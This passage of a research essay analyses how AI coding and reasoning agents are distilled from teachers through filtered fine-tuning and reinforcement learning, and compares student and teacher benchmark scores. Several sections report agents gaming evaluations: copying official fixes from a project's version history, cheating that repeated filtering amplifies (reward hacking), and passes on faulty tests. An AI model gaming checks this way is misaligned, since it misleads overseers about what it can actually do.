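| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
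| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The improvement from 0.405 to 0.421 is fragile because it comes entirely from SciCode, where the original model's score corresponds to 4 of 65 problems and the filtered model's to 11. On the other four tests combined, the filtered model did slightly worse.

The fall to 0.205 is much larger but harder to explain, because a model that copies its own attempts exactly shouldn't change its behaviour at all. *daVinci-Agency* attributes the fall to noisy examples that made the model unlearn earlier abilities. The model may also have failed most of these long tasks. The unfiltered data would then contain much worse behaviour than the model shows on easier tasks, and it may have carried those habits over to them.

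In the main experiment, which added a sixth test, training on 239 trajectories averaging 116 tool calls raised GLM-4.6's average score from 0.441 to 0.475. But training on 2,786 trajectories from single pull requests lowered it to 0.315, so the choice of tasks mattered a lot. The judge was the same model as the student, so much of what the filter added probably came from the human solutions that the judge could see.

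### Strategies that nobody tried

Filtering can't produce a strategy that never appears in the attempts. If the teacher never uses strategy C, then q(C) = 0, so q⁺(C) = 0 in every round. A language model gives almost any behaviour some small probability, so in practice the developer has to collect enough attempts for C to appear at least once. If the teacher uses C once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 has a 90% chance of missing it. If C always works and the batches are large enough to include it, the ratio of C to A doubles every round, and C overtakes A after nine rounds.

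RL has the same limitation, as it did on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles before they gave partial credit.

Imperfect copying can help a student find new strategies. The student might combine one teacher's way of finding a bug with another's way of fixing it, or apply a habit in a situation that its teacher never faced. Many of these departures will fail, but the next round of filtering keeps only the successful attempts, so repeated rounds can build on them. The developer can encourage such departures by sampling at a higher temperature or by choosing tasks on which the familiar strategies don't work.

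Hints are a more direct way to introduce a new strategy. *UFT* (2025) adds a term to the RL objective that trains the model to predict hints, and reports that this raises the limit on what RL can achieve. STaR revealed the answer to the model for a similar purpose.

### Giving the teacher help that the student never sees

*From Patches to Trajectories* uses hints to create demonstrations on tasks that the teacher would otherwise fail. With plain filtering, 70% of its training tasks produced no examples because the teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, never passed their tests. But the tasks were real software issues that human developers had already resolved. The researchers used the human solutions as privileged information, consulting them to make the training data but not showing them to the student.

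For each issue, a model with access to the human solution worked backwards to list the facts and intermediate steps that a developer would need to reach it. Another model removed any item that gave the answer away. The teacher then attempted the issue without seeing the solution or the list. The system sampled continuations ten steps at a time, and could rewrite one step in a continuation to direct the teacher towards something it was about to miss. It chose the shortest continuation that made enough progress, kept the first half, and repeated the process from there. The final repair still had to pass the tests.

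In one case, a program returned every security rule even when the user asked for only one group's rules. Working alone, the teacher spent about 100 steps changing the wrong part of the code and broke an existing test. The system replaced one empty step with a search for how a neighbouring function handled the same kind of request. The teacher then found the right helper function itself and fixed the bug by changing one line.

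In *From Patches to Trajectories*, a 32-billion-parameter student resolved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified after ordinary filtered SFT, 42.4% after training on the same number of trajectories from the paper's new method, and 50.4% after training on all of the method's roughly 1,800 trajectories. The paper attributes the 8.0-point gain from the larger dataset to issues that the unaided teacher would have failed. The larger dataset wouldn't have existed without help for the teacher, but the smaller one was a random sample of it and so already included some of those issues. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of more demonstrations, but can't separate it from any special benefit of harder ones.

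Giving the unaided teacher extra attempts worked less well than the researchers' own method. Four passes over the tasks took about 20% more computing, but the resulting student reached only 43.2%.

The demonstrator was effectively the teacher plus a human solution. When the researchers gave the teacher the relevant facts, a script to reproduce the bug, an analysis and a plan, it resolved 94% of the training issues, up from 29%. So demonstrations can be better than anything an existing agent would produce on its own, without any RL to create a better teacher. But this method requires that people have already solved the tasks.

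### Filtering individual steps

A failed trajectory can contain plenty of good work, and a successful one can contain mistakes, such as the sweeping change in the library repair. Ideally, the student would learn to undo such a change without learning to make it.

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4 Sonnet label the steps in 5,000 failed trajectories. They excluded the harmful steps from the loss but kept them in the history, so the student saw each mistake and learned from what the teacher did next. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on different combinations of data and tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

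| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes, and 5,000 failures without the harmful steps | 32.2% |

Training on failed attempts alone raised the score by more than 20 points. For a weak student with a much stronger teacher, ordinary imitation produced most of the gain, and training on successes instead of failures added about three points. Including failures also hurt performance far less than in *daVinci-Agency*. Filtering steps made the student more reliable but did not increase the number of issues it could solve. It solved 45.8% of them at least once in seven attempts, the same share as when it learned from successes alone.

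The step labels were also unreliable, as Claude identified only 28% of the harmful steps in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand. The simpler rule of ignoring any step that leads to a tool error gained a point or less in *From Patches to Trajectories*.

Whole-trajectory tests are sometimes wrong too. *From Patches to Trajectories* found that 7.6% of Qwen3-Coder's passing trajectories used up their 100-step limit without finishing normally and passed by accident. Repeated filtering can make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose 2% of attempts in the two-strategy example copy the official fix from the project's history and always pass, and the rest are split evenly between A and B. After five rounds of filtering, cheating makes up more than half of attempts. RL has the same problem, known as reward hacking.

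### Choosing among attempts at run time

When someone uses the agent, a developer can also generate several attempts and submit the one that looks best. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this adds after training. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter coding model as Slinko and colleagues, and used MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 as teachers. To prevent cheating, they disabled the commands that let an agent read a project's history. They kept successful trajectories only from issues that the teachers solved on some attempts but not all.

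After filtered SFT, the student resolved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and RL raised this to 61.4%. Song and colleagues then had the agent make eight attempts at each issue and had a language model rank them without running any tests. Submitting the top-ranked attempt resolved 70.8%. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 76.2% of the issues, so the ranking achieved a little under two thirds of the possible gain over 61.4%.

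Selecting from eight times as many attempts raised the score from 61.4% to 70.8% without changing the model, so it would be unfair to compare the 70.8% with a teacher's score on a single attempt. But a developer could fine-tune the agent on the attempts that the ranking model selected, which would be rejection sampling again and could preserve some of the gain when the agent makes only one attempt.

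### Whether to call it imitation or reinforcement learning

Researchers often classify filtered training by its loss. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, lists repeated training on a model's own output as a kind of SFT, alongside imitation of stronger models. *UFT* also puts rejection sampling under SFT, and *CUA-Master* uses the term RL only for its final stage. One practical reason for this is that the training code is ordinary next-token prediction and doesn't use failures. Another is that a developer can store the examples, sell them, or train on them without an environment to run an agent in. The results also tend to be worse than those of full RL.

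Filtered SFT more clearly counts as RL when the model learns from its own scored attempts. If the developer makes only one small update before collecting new attempts, filtered SFT is an RL algorithm with a pass-or-fail reward, apart from the size of the update. With larger updates, it approximates RL more crudely, but the model can still discover by trial and error which strategies work. A ban on RL defined only by the loss function would not cover this kind of training.

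A more useful test asks who generated the attempts, what scored them, and whether the process repeats.

| Example | Who made the attempts | What scored them | Does it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all of an agent's recorded runs | Another agent | Nothing | No |
| Slinko and colleagues | Another agent | Tests, and a model that labelled steps | No |
| *From Patches to Trajectories* | Another agent, with hints from human solutions | Tests, and models that checked progress | No |
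| *daVinci-Agency* | The model itself | The model, using human solutions | No |
| STaR | The model itself | Known answers | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | The model itself | Automatic checks of answers and format | Yes |

One round of training on another agent's successes is best described as imitation with selection. The student can beat the agent's usual performance, but without hints or generalisation it learns only what the agent did at least once. STaR is better described as RL, because the model trains on its own scored attempts and can keep improving without a better teacher. *daVinci-Agency* performed one round of the same process.

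Applying this test requires looking at the whole training process, not just one model. A developer could train two models in alternation, each on the other's successful attempts. Neither would learn from its own attempts, but the pair could improve much as a single model does when trained on its own successes. Attempts should therefore count as a model's own if they come from any model that the same process is improving.

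## How close distilled agents come to their teachers

Averaging, combining and filtering can each lift a student above its teacher under the right conditions. Measuring how often that happens requires scores for students and their own teachers on the same test, which DeepSeek published for reasoning models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt. Its students built on Qwen models solved 72.6% (32 billion parameters), 69.7% (14 billion), 55.5% (7 billion) and 28.9% (1.5 billion).

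Larger students generally came closer to the teacher, but a student built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 70.0%, slightly fewer than the 32-billion-parameter one. All these models worked without tools, so their scores are only weak evidence about agents.

### Coding agents and their teachers

Coding agents are usually tested on SWE-bench Verified, and a fair comparison requires running the student and teacher in the same harness. When Song and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.1 in R2E-Gym, an open harness, it resolved 68.4% of the issues, compared with a published 74.0% in an in-house harness. GLM-4.7 resolved 66.2% in R2E-Gym and 73.8% in-house. Comparing a student's R2E-Gym score with its teacher's published score would therefore make the student look six to eight points worse than it is.

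The *Kimi-Dev* paper (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a teacher with two students in the same harness, SWE-agent. The teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 62.3% of the issues. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an earlier student with 32 billion parameters, learned from 5,016 of the teacher's trajectories and resolved 40.2%. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter Kimi-Dev on the same trajectories, and it resolved 48.6%.

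Two other groups used Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher and OpenHands as the harness. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far SFT could go without RL. They used about 14,100 trajectories that passed the tests and 4,000 in which the teacher found the right files but failed to fix the bug. Their 32-billion-parameter student improved from 23.2% to 52.6%. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used about 313,000 trajectories, and their student of the same size reached 62.2%.

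In *Marathoner*, the most recent study, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for tasks that take an agent hours. They fine-tuned it on 40,820 successful trajectories from Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's large open model, and then trained it further with RL.

The first two rows of the table show scores on AIME 2024, and the rest show scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Teacher | Student | Trajectories | Filtered for success? | Tools | Teacher's score | Student's score |
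|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen, 1.5 billion | about 800,000 | Yes, for reasoning | None | 79.8% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen, 32 billion | about 800,000 | Yes, for reasoning | None | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent-LM-32B | 5,016 | Yes | SWE-agent | 62.3% | 40.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi-Dev, 72 billion (RL before imitation) | 5,016 | Yes | SWE-agent | 62.3% | 48.6% |
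| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-Lego, 8 billion | about 18,100 | Partly | OpenHands | 69.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-Lego, 32 billion | about 18,100 | Partly | OpenHands | 69.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-HERO, 32 billion | about 313,000 | No | OpenHands | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 | SWE-Master, 32 billion (before RL) | 12,567 | Yes | R2E-Gym | 68.4% and 66.2% (their successors) | 57.8% |
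| Kimi K3 | Marathoner, 9 billion (RL after imitation) | 40,820 | Yes | Claude Code | 86.2% | 77.5% |

Every student in the table scores below its teacher. Among the tool-using students discussed so far, Agentic-R1 still comes closest to being an exception, because it narrowly beat one of its two teachers on a set of mathematics problems. Ludwig and colleagues list two other students trained by SFT with comparable scores, OpenSWE-32B at 62.4% and SERA-32B at 54.2%, but don't give the scores of these students' teachers. These results therefore show only that SFT can produce a fairly good agent.

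### Comparing scores across studies

Differences of a few points between rows of the table mean little, partly because some studies let agents read a project's version history, which may contain the official fix. Tao and colleagues' larger student resolved 57.6% of the issues with the history available and 52.6% without it. But the score of Song and colleagues' RL-trained agent fell from 61.4% to 58.4% when it could read the history, perhaps because it had never practised this form of cheating.

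The benchmark also has problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 issues, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 issues) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the issues in training. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed". Kimi K3 passed 431 issues (86.2%), but only 418 have no known fault, so it must have passed at least 13 with faulty tests, by luck or because it had seen the fixes.

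Comparing a student with its teacher within one study removes some of these problems, since both take the same tests, but the two models may still have seen different fixes during pretraining.

### Nearly level until the tests run

Of the coding students in the table, SWE-HERO is the closest to plain imitation. For most of its training data, Ludwig and colleagues gave the teacher a sandbox in which it could read and edit files but couldn't run the program or its tests. This let them use projects that are hard to install. They discarded attempts that tried to run code, hit the step limit, changed nothing or edited the test files, but they didn't check whether the repairs worked. They kept 300,000 attempts, two for each of 150,000 code changes.

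They then added about 13,000 trajectories in which the teacher could run code, and again kept the failures. Fine-tuning on this second set alone gave a student that resolved 55.7% of the issues, compared with 62.2% after both stages. The student therefore got close to its teacher without filtering out failures, which suggests that many varied demonstrations can make up for the lack of a filter.

Ludwig and colleagues tested both models with and without the ability to run code. They also used SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in various programming languages. The student had trained only on Python.

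| Test | Teacher, no code running | Student, no code running | Teacher, code running | Student, code running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% | 57.7% | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 44.3% | 42.2% | 54.7% | 44.1% |

When neither model could run code, the student was about two points behind the teacher on both tests. Running code added about ten points to the teacher's score on each test, but only 4.5 and 1.9 points to the student's. The student nearly matched the teacher at reading and editing a project, but it was much worse at learning from the results of its own actions, which is a large part of agentic skill.

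The gap with code execution may be somewhat smaller than the table shows. When Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, it reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 69.6% with a limit of 500 turns and 67.0% with a limit of 100. Ludwig and colleagues limited their student to 100 turns, so if their table repeats Alibaba's higher figure, the gap at equal turn limits is about five points.

The student may benefit less from running code because it was trained on about 23 times as many trajectories without code execution as with it. Using feedback may also be harder to learn by imitation, because a student makes mistakes that its teacher wouldn't and so gets error messages that rarely appear in the teacher's trajectories. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of trajectory would help to separate these explanations.

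### Longer tasks

Marathoner has the highest SWE-bench Verified score of any student in the table, although it is one of the smallest. It trails its teacher by much more on the study's other tests. The last column gives the share of the original gap between the base model and Kimi K3 that training closed. Burns and colleagues used the same kind of measure for students of weak teachers.

| Test | Base model | Marathoner | Kimi K3 | Gap closed |
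|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing issues) | 43.8 | 77.5 | 86.2 | 79% |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole project) | 17.9 | 34.7 | 48.9 | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 27.3 | 57.2 | 86.4 | 51% |
| FrontierSWE (expert-level engineering) | 10.2 | 26.4 | 79.8 | 23% |
| SWE-Marathon (very long projects) | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 | 23% |

Training closed most of the gap on ordinary software issues but less than a quarter of it on the two hardest tests. On FrontierSWE, Marathoner worked for 3.6 hours and made 648 tool calls per task on average, so it had learned to keep going for a long time, but it usually didn't succeed.

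Zhang, Ou and colleagues say that their model, Marathoner, surpasses a "strong proprietary model", which is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, not Marathoner's teacher. Marathoner beat Gemini by 0.5 points on FrontierSWE, which has only 17 tasks, and by 2.3 points on SWE-Marathon, which has only 20. Gemini also used a different harness.

The scores also don't isolate imitation's contribution, because they were all measured after RL. Increasing the number of RL tasks from 1,000 to 8,000 steadily improved results on FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench, so at least part of the gain came from the model's own attempts. Filtering the teacher's trajectories probably helped too. Even with both, a model of this size did not outscore its teacher on any of the five tests.

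### Getting stuck

One common failure is what *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* calls progress stagnation. In one example, GPT-4.1 looks for a fact on the web and adjusts its searches based on what it finds. A student with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's successful trajectories, repeats almost the same search until it runs out of turns or gives a wrong answer.

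To measure this, the researchers compared what an agent thought and did at each turn with all its earlier turns:

Sᵢ = max over j < i of similarity(turn i, turn j)

A score near 1 means the agent is repeating something it has already tried. When the researchers measured similarity by overlap in wording, some students scored close to 0.9 late in a task. Students repeated themselves more than the teacher did, and the difference grew as the students got smaller and the tasks got longer. The same pattern appeared when they measured similarity of meaning or had another language model judge whether the agent was making progress.

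The problem also occurred on tasks from the training data, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the whole cause. A likely explanation is that the teacher's successful trajectories rarely contain several failed searches in a row, so the student sees few examples of how to recover from them. Language models also tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so each repetition can make the next one more likely.

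The researchers reduced stagnation and raised success rates by having the student attempt the training tasks itself, then training it to prefer the teacher's trajectories to its own. The push was stronger when the student had repeated itself more than the teacher or reached a different answer. But the method uses the student's own scored attempts and can be repeated over several rounds, so it is closer to RL than pure imitation is.

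In Tao and colleagues' study, the student picked up the routine of fixing bugs sooner than the judgement needed to do it well. Early in training, its most common failure was not reproducing the bug, at 39% of failures. That problem disappeared after one pass through the data, but running out of turns then rose to 35%. By the fourth pass, the student mostly failed by editing the wrong place or writing an incorrect fix.

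A student can closely resemble its teacher and still be much less successful. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how often ten coding agents used different sequences of actions, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical habits and grows as they differ. The divergence between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student SWE-agent-LM-32B was 0.25, about half the typical distance between other pairs of models. Both agents were unusually likely to create a new file and then immediately run a test. Yet in Yang and colleagues' comparison, the student's issue resolution rate was 22 percentage points lower than the teacher's. Such habits might help an inspector identify a student's teacher, but they are a poor guide to the student's capability.

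### Reinforcement learning before and after imitation

In Song and colleagues' SWE-Master, RL after imitation (SFT) raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score by 3.6 points and the 4-billion-parameter student's by 5.8, from 27.6% to 33.4%. These gains are useful, but SFT had already added far more to the larger model's score, which started at about 6%.

The RL-trained agent ran more tests, made more edits and used more of its turns. At first, it also had a habit that imitation had not removed: in about 20% of attempts, it kept writing and changing tests until it ran out of time, turns or tokens, without submitting a fix. Song and colleagues found that about 24% of these attempts had already solved the problem. They began submitting the agent's work automatically when it hit a limit, and gave these submissions half the usual reward if the fix was correct. Before this change, rewards had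 fallen until training collapsed.

RL's advantage almost disappeared when a ranking model chose among eight attempts, with the student resolving 70.2% of the issues before RL and 70.8% after it. So RL seems mainly to have helped the student succeed on its first attempt at issues it could already sometimes solve, as in most of the mathematics experiments.

Yang and colleagues trained Kimi-Dev with RL before fine-tuning it on Claude's agent trajectories. They started with a general Qwen model and trained it on about 150 billion tokens of software data. They then fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about bugs, and used RL to improve its code edits within a fixed repair procedure. To find out which stage helped, they fine-tuned a copy of the model from each stage on the same Claude trajectories.

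After training on all 5,016 trajectories, the original Qwen model resolved the issue in 578 of 1,500 attempts (three for each issue), or 38.5%. The version that had already been through every stage did so in 718, or 47.9%. Both learned from the same teacher and the same demonstrations, so the gap of more than nine points came from the better starting model. That model needed only about 100 trajectories to match the original model's best score.

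RL provided only part of this head start. The fully trained version did best in nearly every comparison, but the version with only the extra software data did about as well after 200 trajectories. A developer could therefore get much of this advantage from more pretraining, without doing any RL of its own.

NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model released in 2025, overtook its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. It learned to reason largely from R1's solutions. NVIDIA reported that SFT brought it close to R1, but that it needed RL to surpass it. After RL, it scored 76.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. This fits the view that imitation stops at the teacher's level, but it is only one model, tested on reasoning, and different demonstrations might have taken SFT further.

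### Small students, large teachers

All these comparisons are biased towards finding a gap, because researchers usually distil an agent to get a smaller, cheaper one. Qwen3-Coder, for example, has 15 times as many parameters as its largest students here. A smaller student may fall short because it can't store as much knowledge or follow as long a history, even if the trajectories contain everything it needs to learn.

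Size explains only part of how well a student performs. Qwen3-Coder uses only about 35 billion of its 480 billion parameters for any one token, so a 32-billion-parameter student that uses all its parameters does a similar amount of computation per token. In Ludwig and colleagues' study, increasing the student from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised its score from 52.7% to 60.8%, but increasing it to 32 billion added only another 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues' original 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on Claude's trajectories, did no better than the 32-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM, which started from a model specialised in code.

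These results suggest that the choice of base model and data can matter more than size, but they don't show what would happen if the student started out as strong as its teacher. A direct test would take a base model at least as capable as the one behind the teacher, fine-tune it on the teacher's trajectories without any RL, and run both agents in the same harness. Ideally, the base model would also have seen no agent trajectories during pretraining. *daVinci-Agency* came closest to this test in terms of size, because it trained GLM-4.6 on the model's own filtered work. GLM-4.6 improved slightly, but it had already been through its developer's full training.

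## Whether distillation has moved the frontier or only narrowed the gap

Even if every student model falls short of its teacher, the company that trains the student may still catch up with the teacher's developer, because it can add its own work to what it copies. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, made this distinction in mid-2026 after visiting most of China's leading AI developers. He wrote that a distilled student "can never be more capable than the teacher model", and suggested that tolerating some distillation might even help keep a competitor behind. But he also thought that resourceful people who start by copying do end up ahead of the people they copied. The four-step argument depends on whether such a company needs RL to build a model more capable than the teacher.

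### Three ways to compete with less compute

In April 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI considered how a developer with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. The developer could improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders, reproduce their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. In Epoch's view, only the first could take the developer past the frontier, and the other two mainly help it catch up. Any of the three has to help the smaller developer more than it helps the leaders, since an improvement that benefits everyone equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

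Epoch doubts that the first two pass this test. A shortage of compute does push developers to invent efficient methods, as DeepSeek has done, but testing new ideas also takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Copying other people's innovations certainly works. Academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. But the leaders can copy innovations too, and they keep improving during the months a rival needs to train a model that uses a copied idea.

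Distillation favours the smaller developer more clearly, because someone else has already paid for the teacher. Epoch's guess is that it cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, and it admits that the evidence is patchy:

- Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, that would otherwise have taken several times more pretraining compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more.
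- Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth of the tokens. Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper bound, because other improvements contributed to it.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

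DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen students in the first example on about 800,000 written samples, so a company that can see only a rival's text could do the same. Epoch incorrectly describes the students as having learned from R1's output probabilities, which a commercial interface normally hides.

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and its rival has 1. If distillation triples what the rival gets out of its compute, the rival performs as if it had 3 units. It then needs a further factor of 3.3 from new methods or hardware to match the leader, instead of a factor of 10. Epoch points out that catching up can make later overtaking easier in this way. Copying also saves the rival money on research, which it can spend on its own. But if imitation has a ceiling, the tripling only works below the teacher's level. To pass the leader, the rival would need something else, such as RL, a stronger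 base model or a new algorithm.

Epoch adds that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks without being as capable in general, and that the leaders could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. It also expects a developer that distils to need its own RL for reasoning across many kinds of environment. It tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without removing it. It doesn't rule out a developer with little compute reaching the frontier, especially if someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

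### What the copied data is for

The amount of distilled data a company collects is a poor guide to how much it gains. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes only about 150,000 of more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, and the rest to Moonshot and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped to build Olmo 3, considers DeepSeek's share too small to have much effect on a model. Two days after the accusation, Tiger Brokers' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* (2026) reported that Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in July, after the US government made a further accusation against Moonshot. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's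 translation with commentary, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Lambert wrote that developers use such data for SFT or midtraining, to give a model its first examples of how to reason about a kind of problem. It helps most when a developer moves into a field where its rivals are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The developer collects suitable prompts, which is often the hardest part, gets a frontier model to answer them, and fine-tunes on the answers. It then does much more work, generating more data, filtering it in something like rejection sampling, and running RL at length on the model's own attempts. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before companies scaled up RL, when SFT contributed a larger share of a model's final performance.

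He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two projects that publish their training data, have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. Lu and Liu found something similar when they used teachers during pretraining. The student's own starting point evidently matters too, because if a student simply reached its teacher's level, minus some loss in copying, a stronger teacher should always produce a better student.

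In June 2026, Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, reached much the same conclusion as Lambert. He calls distilled data a "cold start" for RL, because a few good examples make the model's first successes much more likely. After that, the model improves by learning from its own attempts. Millidge thinks a developer cut off from every stronger model could get started by using rejection sampling on its own model's attempts, though this would take some extra compute. In his experience, the first successes are rarely what holds developers back. They struggle more to build varied environments that the model can't cheat and to score attempts reliably.

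Lambert and Millidge both build models and use data that other models generated, so they know the practical side well. But neither compares a large agent trained with distilled data to the same agent trained without it. If they are right, distillation has mostly narrowed the gap, and RL is the work that could move the frontier. This fits the claim that an imitator can't exceed its demonstrator. It fits equally well with the possibility that imitation could go further, but RL is the easier way to get there once a developer has the environments.

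### Students that may have overtaken their teachers

Lambert argues that a student model can surpass its teacher with fast iteration and good data. In February he wrote that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of Opus, its largest, and that much of this lead came from Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from versions of Opus. He thought the Sonnet model was 3.5. He therefore believes distillation doesn't prevent Chinese models from passing American ones, though he thinks they are unlikely to.

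This is Lambert's account, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already contradicted. In January 2025, he wrote that Anthropic had not used a bigger or more expensive model in any way to train 3.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, he was responding to speculation that Anthropic had used data from an unreleased Opus 3.5. His wording would also rule out any other large Opus model.

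Lambert may have had a different Sonnet in mind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Sonnet 4.5 scored 147.2 and Opus 4.1, released about eight weeks earlier, scored 144.7, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. Amodei's denial doesn't cover Sonnet 4.5, but the higher score is no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 learned from Opus. Even if it did, Anthropic also uses RL, so the score wouldn't show that imitation was what made Sonnet better than Opus.

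Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is just as hard to interpret. Soon after its release in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. A Russian-language report on the accusation (The Insider, 2026) said that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, including programming, but not Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If Kratsios is right, K3 remained weaker than the model it was distilled from. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have affected K3 much. If K3 instead learned from the Claude models of early 2026, it has probably overtaken them, because it beats the newer Opus 4.8 on several tests.

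Neither version isolates the effect of imitation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation, and some also pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that Moonshot had not commented on the accusation.

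### A steady lag with two explanations

If imitation only narrows the gap, developers that depend on it should stay behind. Many people see this pattern in open models. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by an average of four months from January to May 2026.

To get these figures, Epoch takes the best open model available on each day and finds the last date on which the best model in the world wasn't significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples Epoch draws to represent the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must instead have the higher score, the lag in 2026 grows from four months to six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5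 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was already five months old.

The true lag is probably even longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. It also notes that closed developers don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) lists reports of a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

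If the ceiling claim is true, we should expect a steady lag. Suppose a developer only copies, and needs six months after each new frontier model comes out to collect outputs, train its own model and prepare a release. It will match every frontier model six months late and never get ahead.

A second developer never copies anyone and has 3.3 times less compute than the leader. If effective compute (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows tenfold a year for both, the second developer always has what the leader had at an earlier time:

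lag = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth) = log 3.3 / log 10 ≈ 0.52 years

This is also about six months, and it stays constant as long as the ratio does. Someone who saw only the two companies' scores couldn't tell which one was copying.

Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. K2.5 scored 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5, which was then nearly six months old. Moonshot had evidently become more efficient. Distillation may explain part of that, and so may half a year of progress in published methods.

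Epoch also measures the lag between the wrong groups, because it sorts models by whether anyone can download them, not by how their developers trained them. OpenAI has released open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best ones closed. It would be better to compare developers that distil heavily with developers that don't. Xu suggests that independent Chinese companies distil because they lack data, while those inside large technology groups have plenty from other parts of the business. Anthropic hadn't named Alibaba in February, and on the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max that scored 150.2. The two models' scores differ by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. This hints that distilling from Claude gave Moonshot no large advantage, but Alibaba may have distilled from another company's models too.

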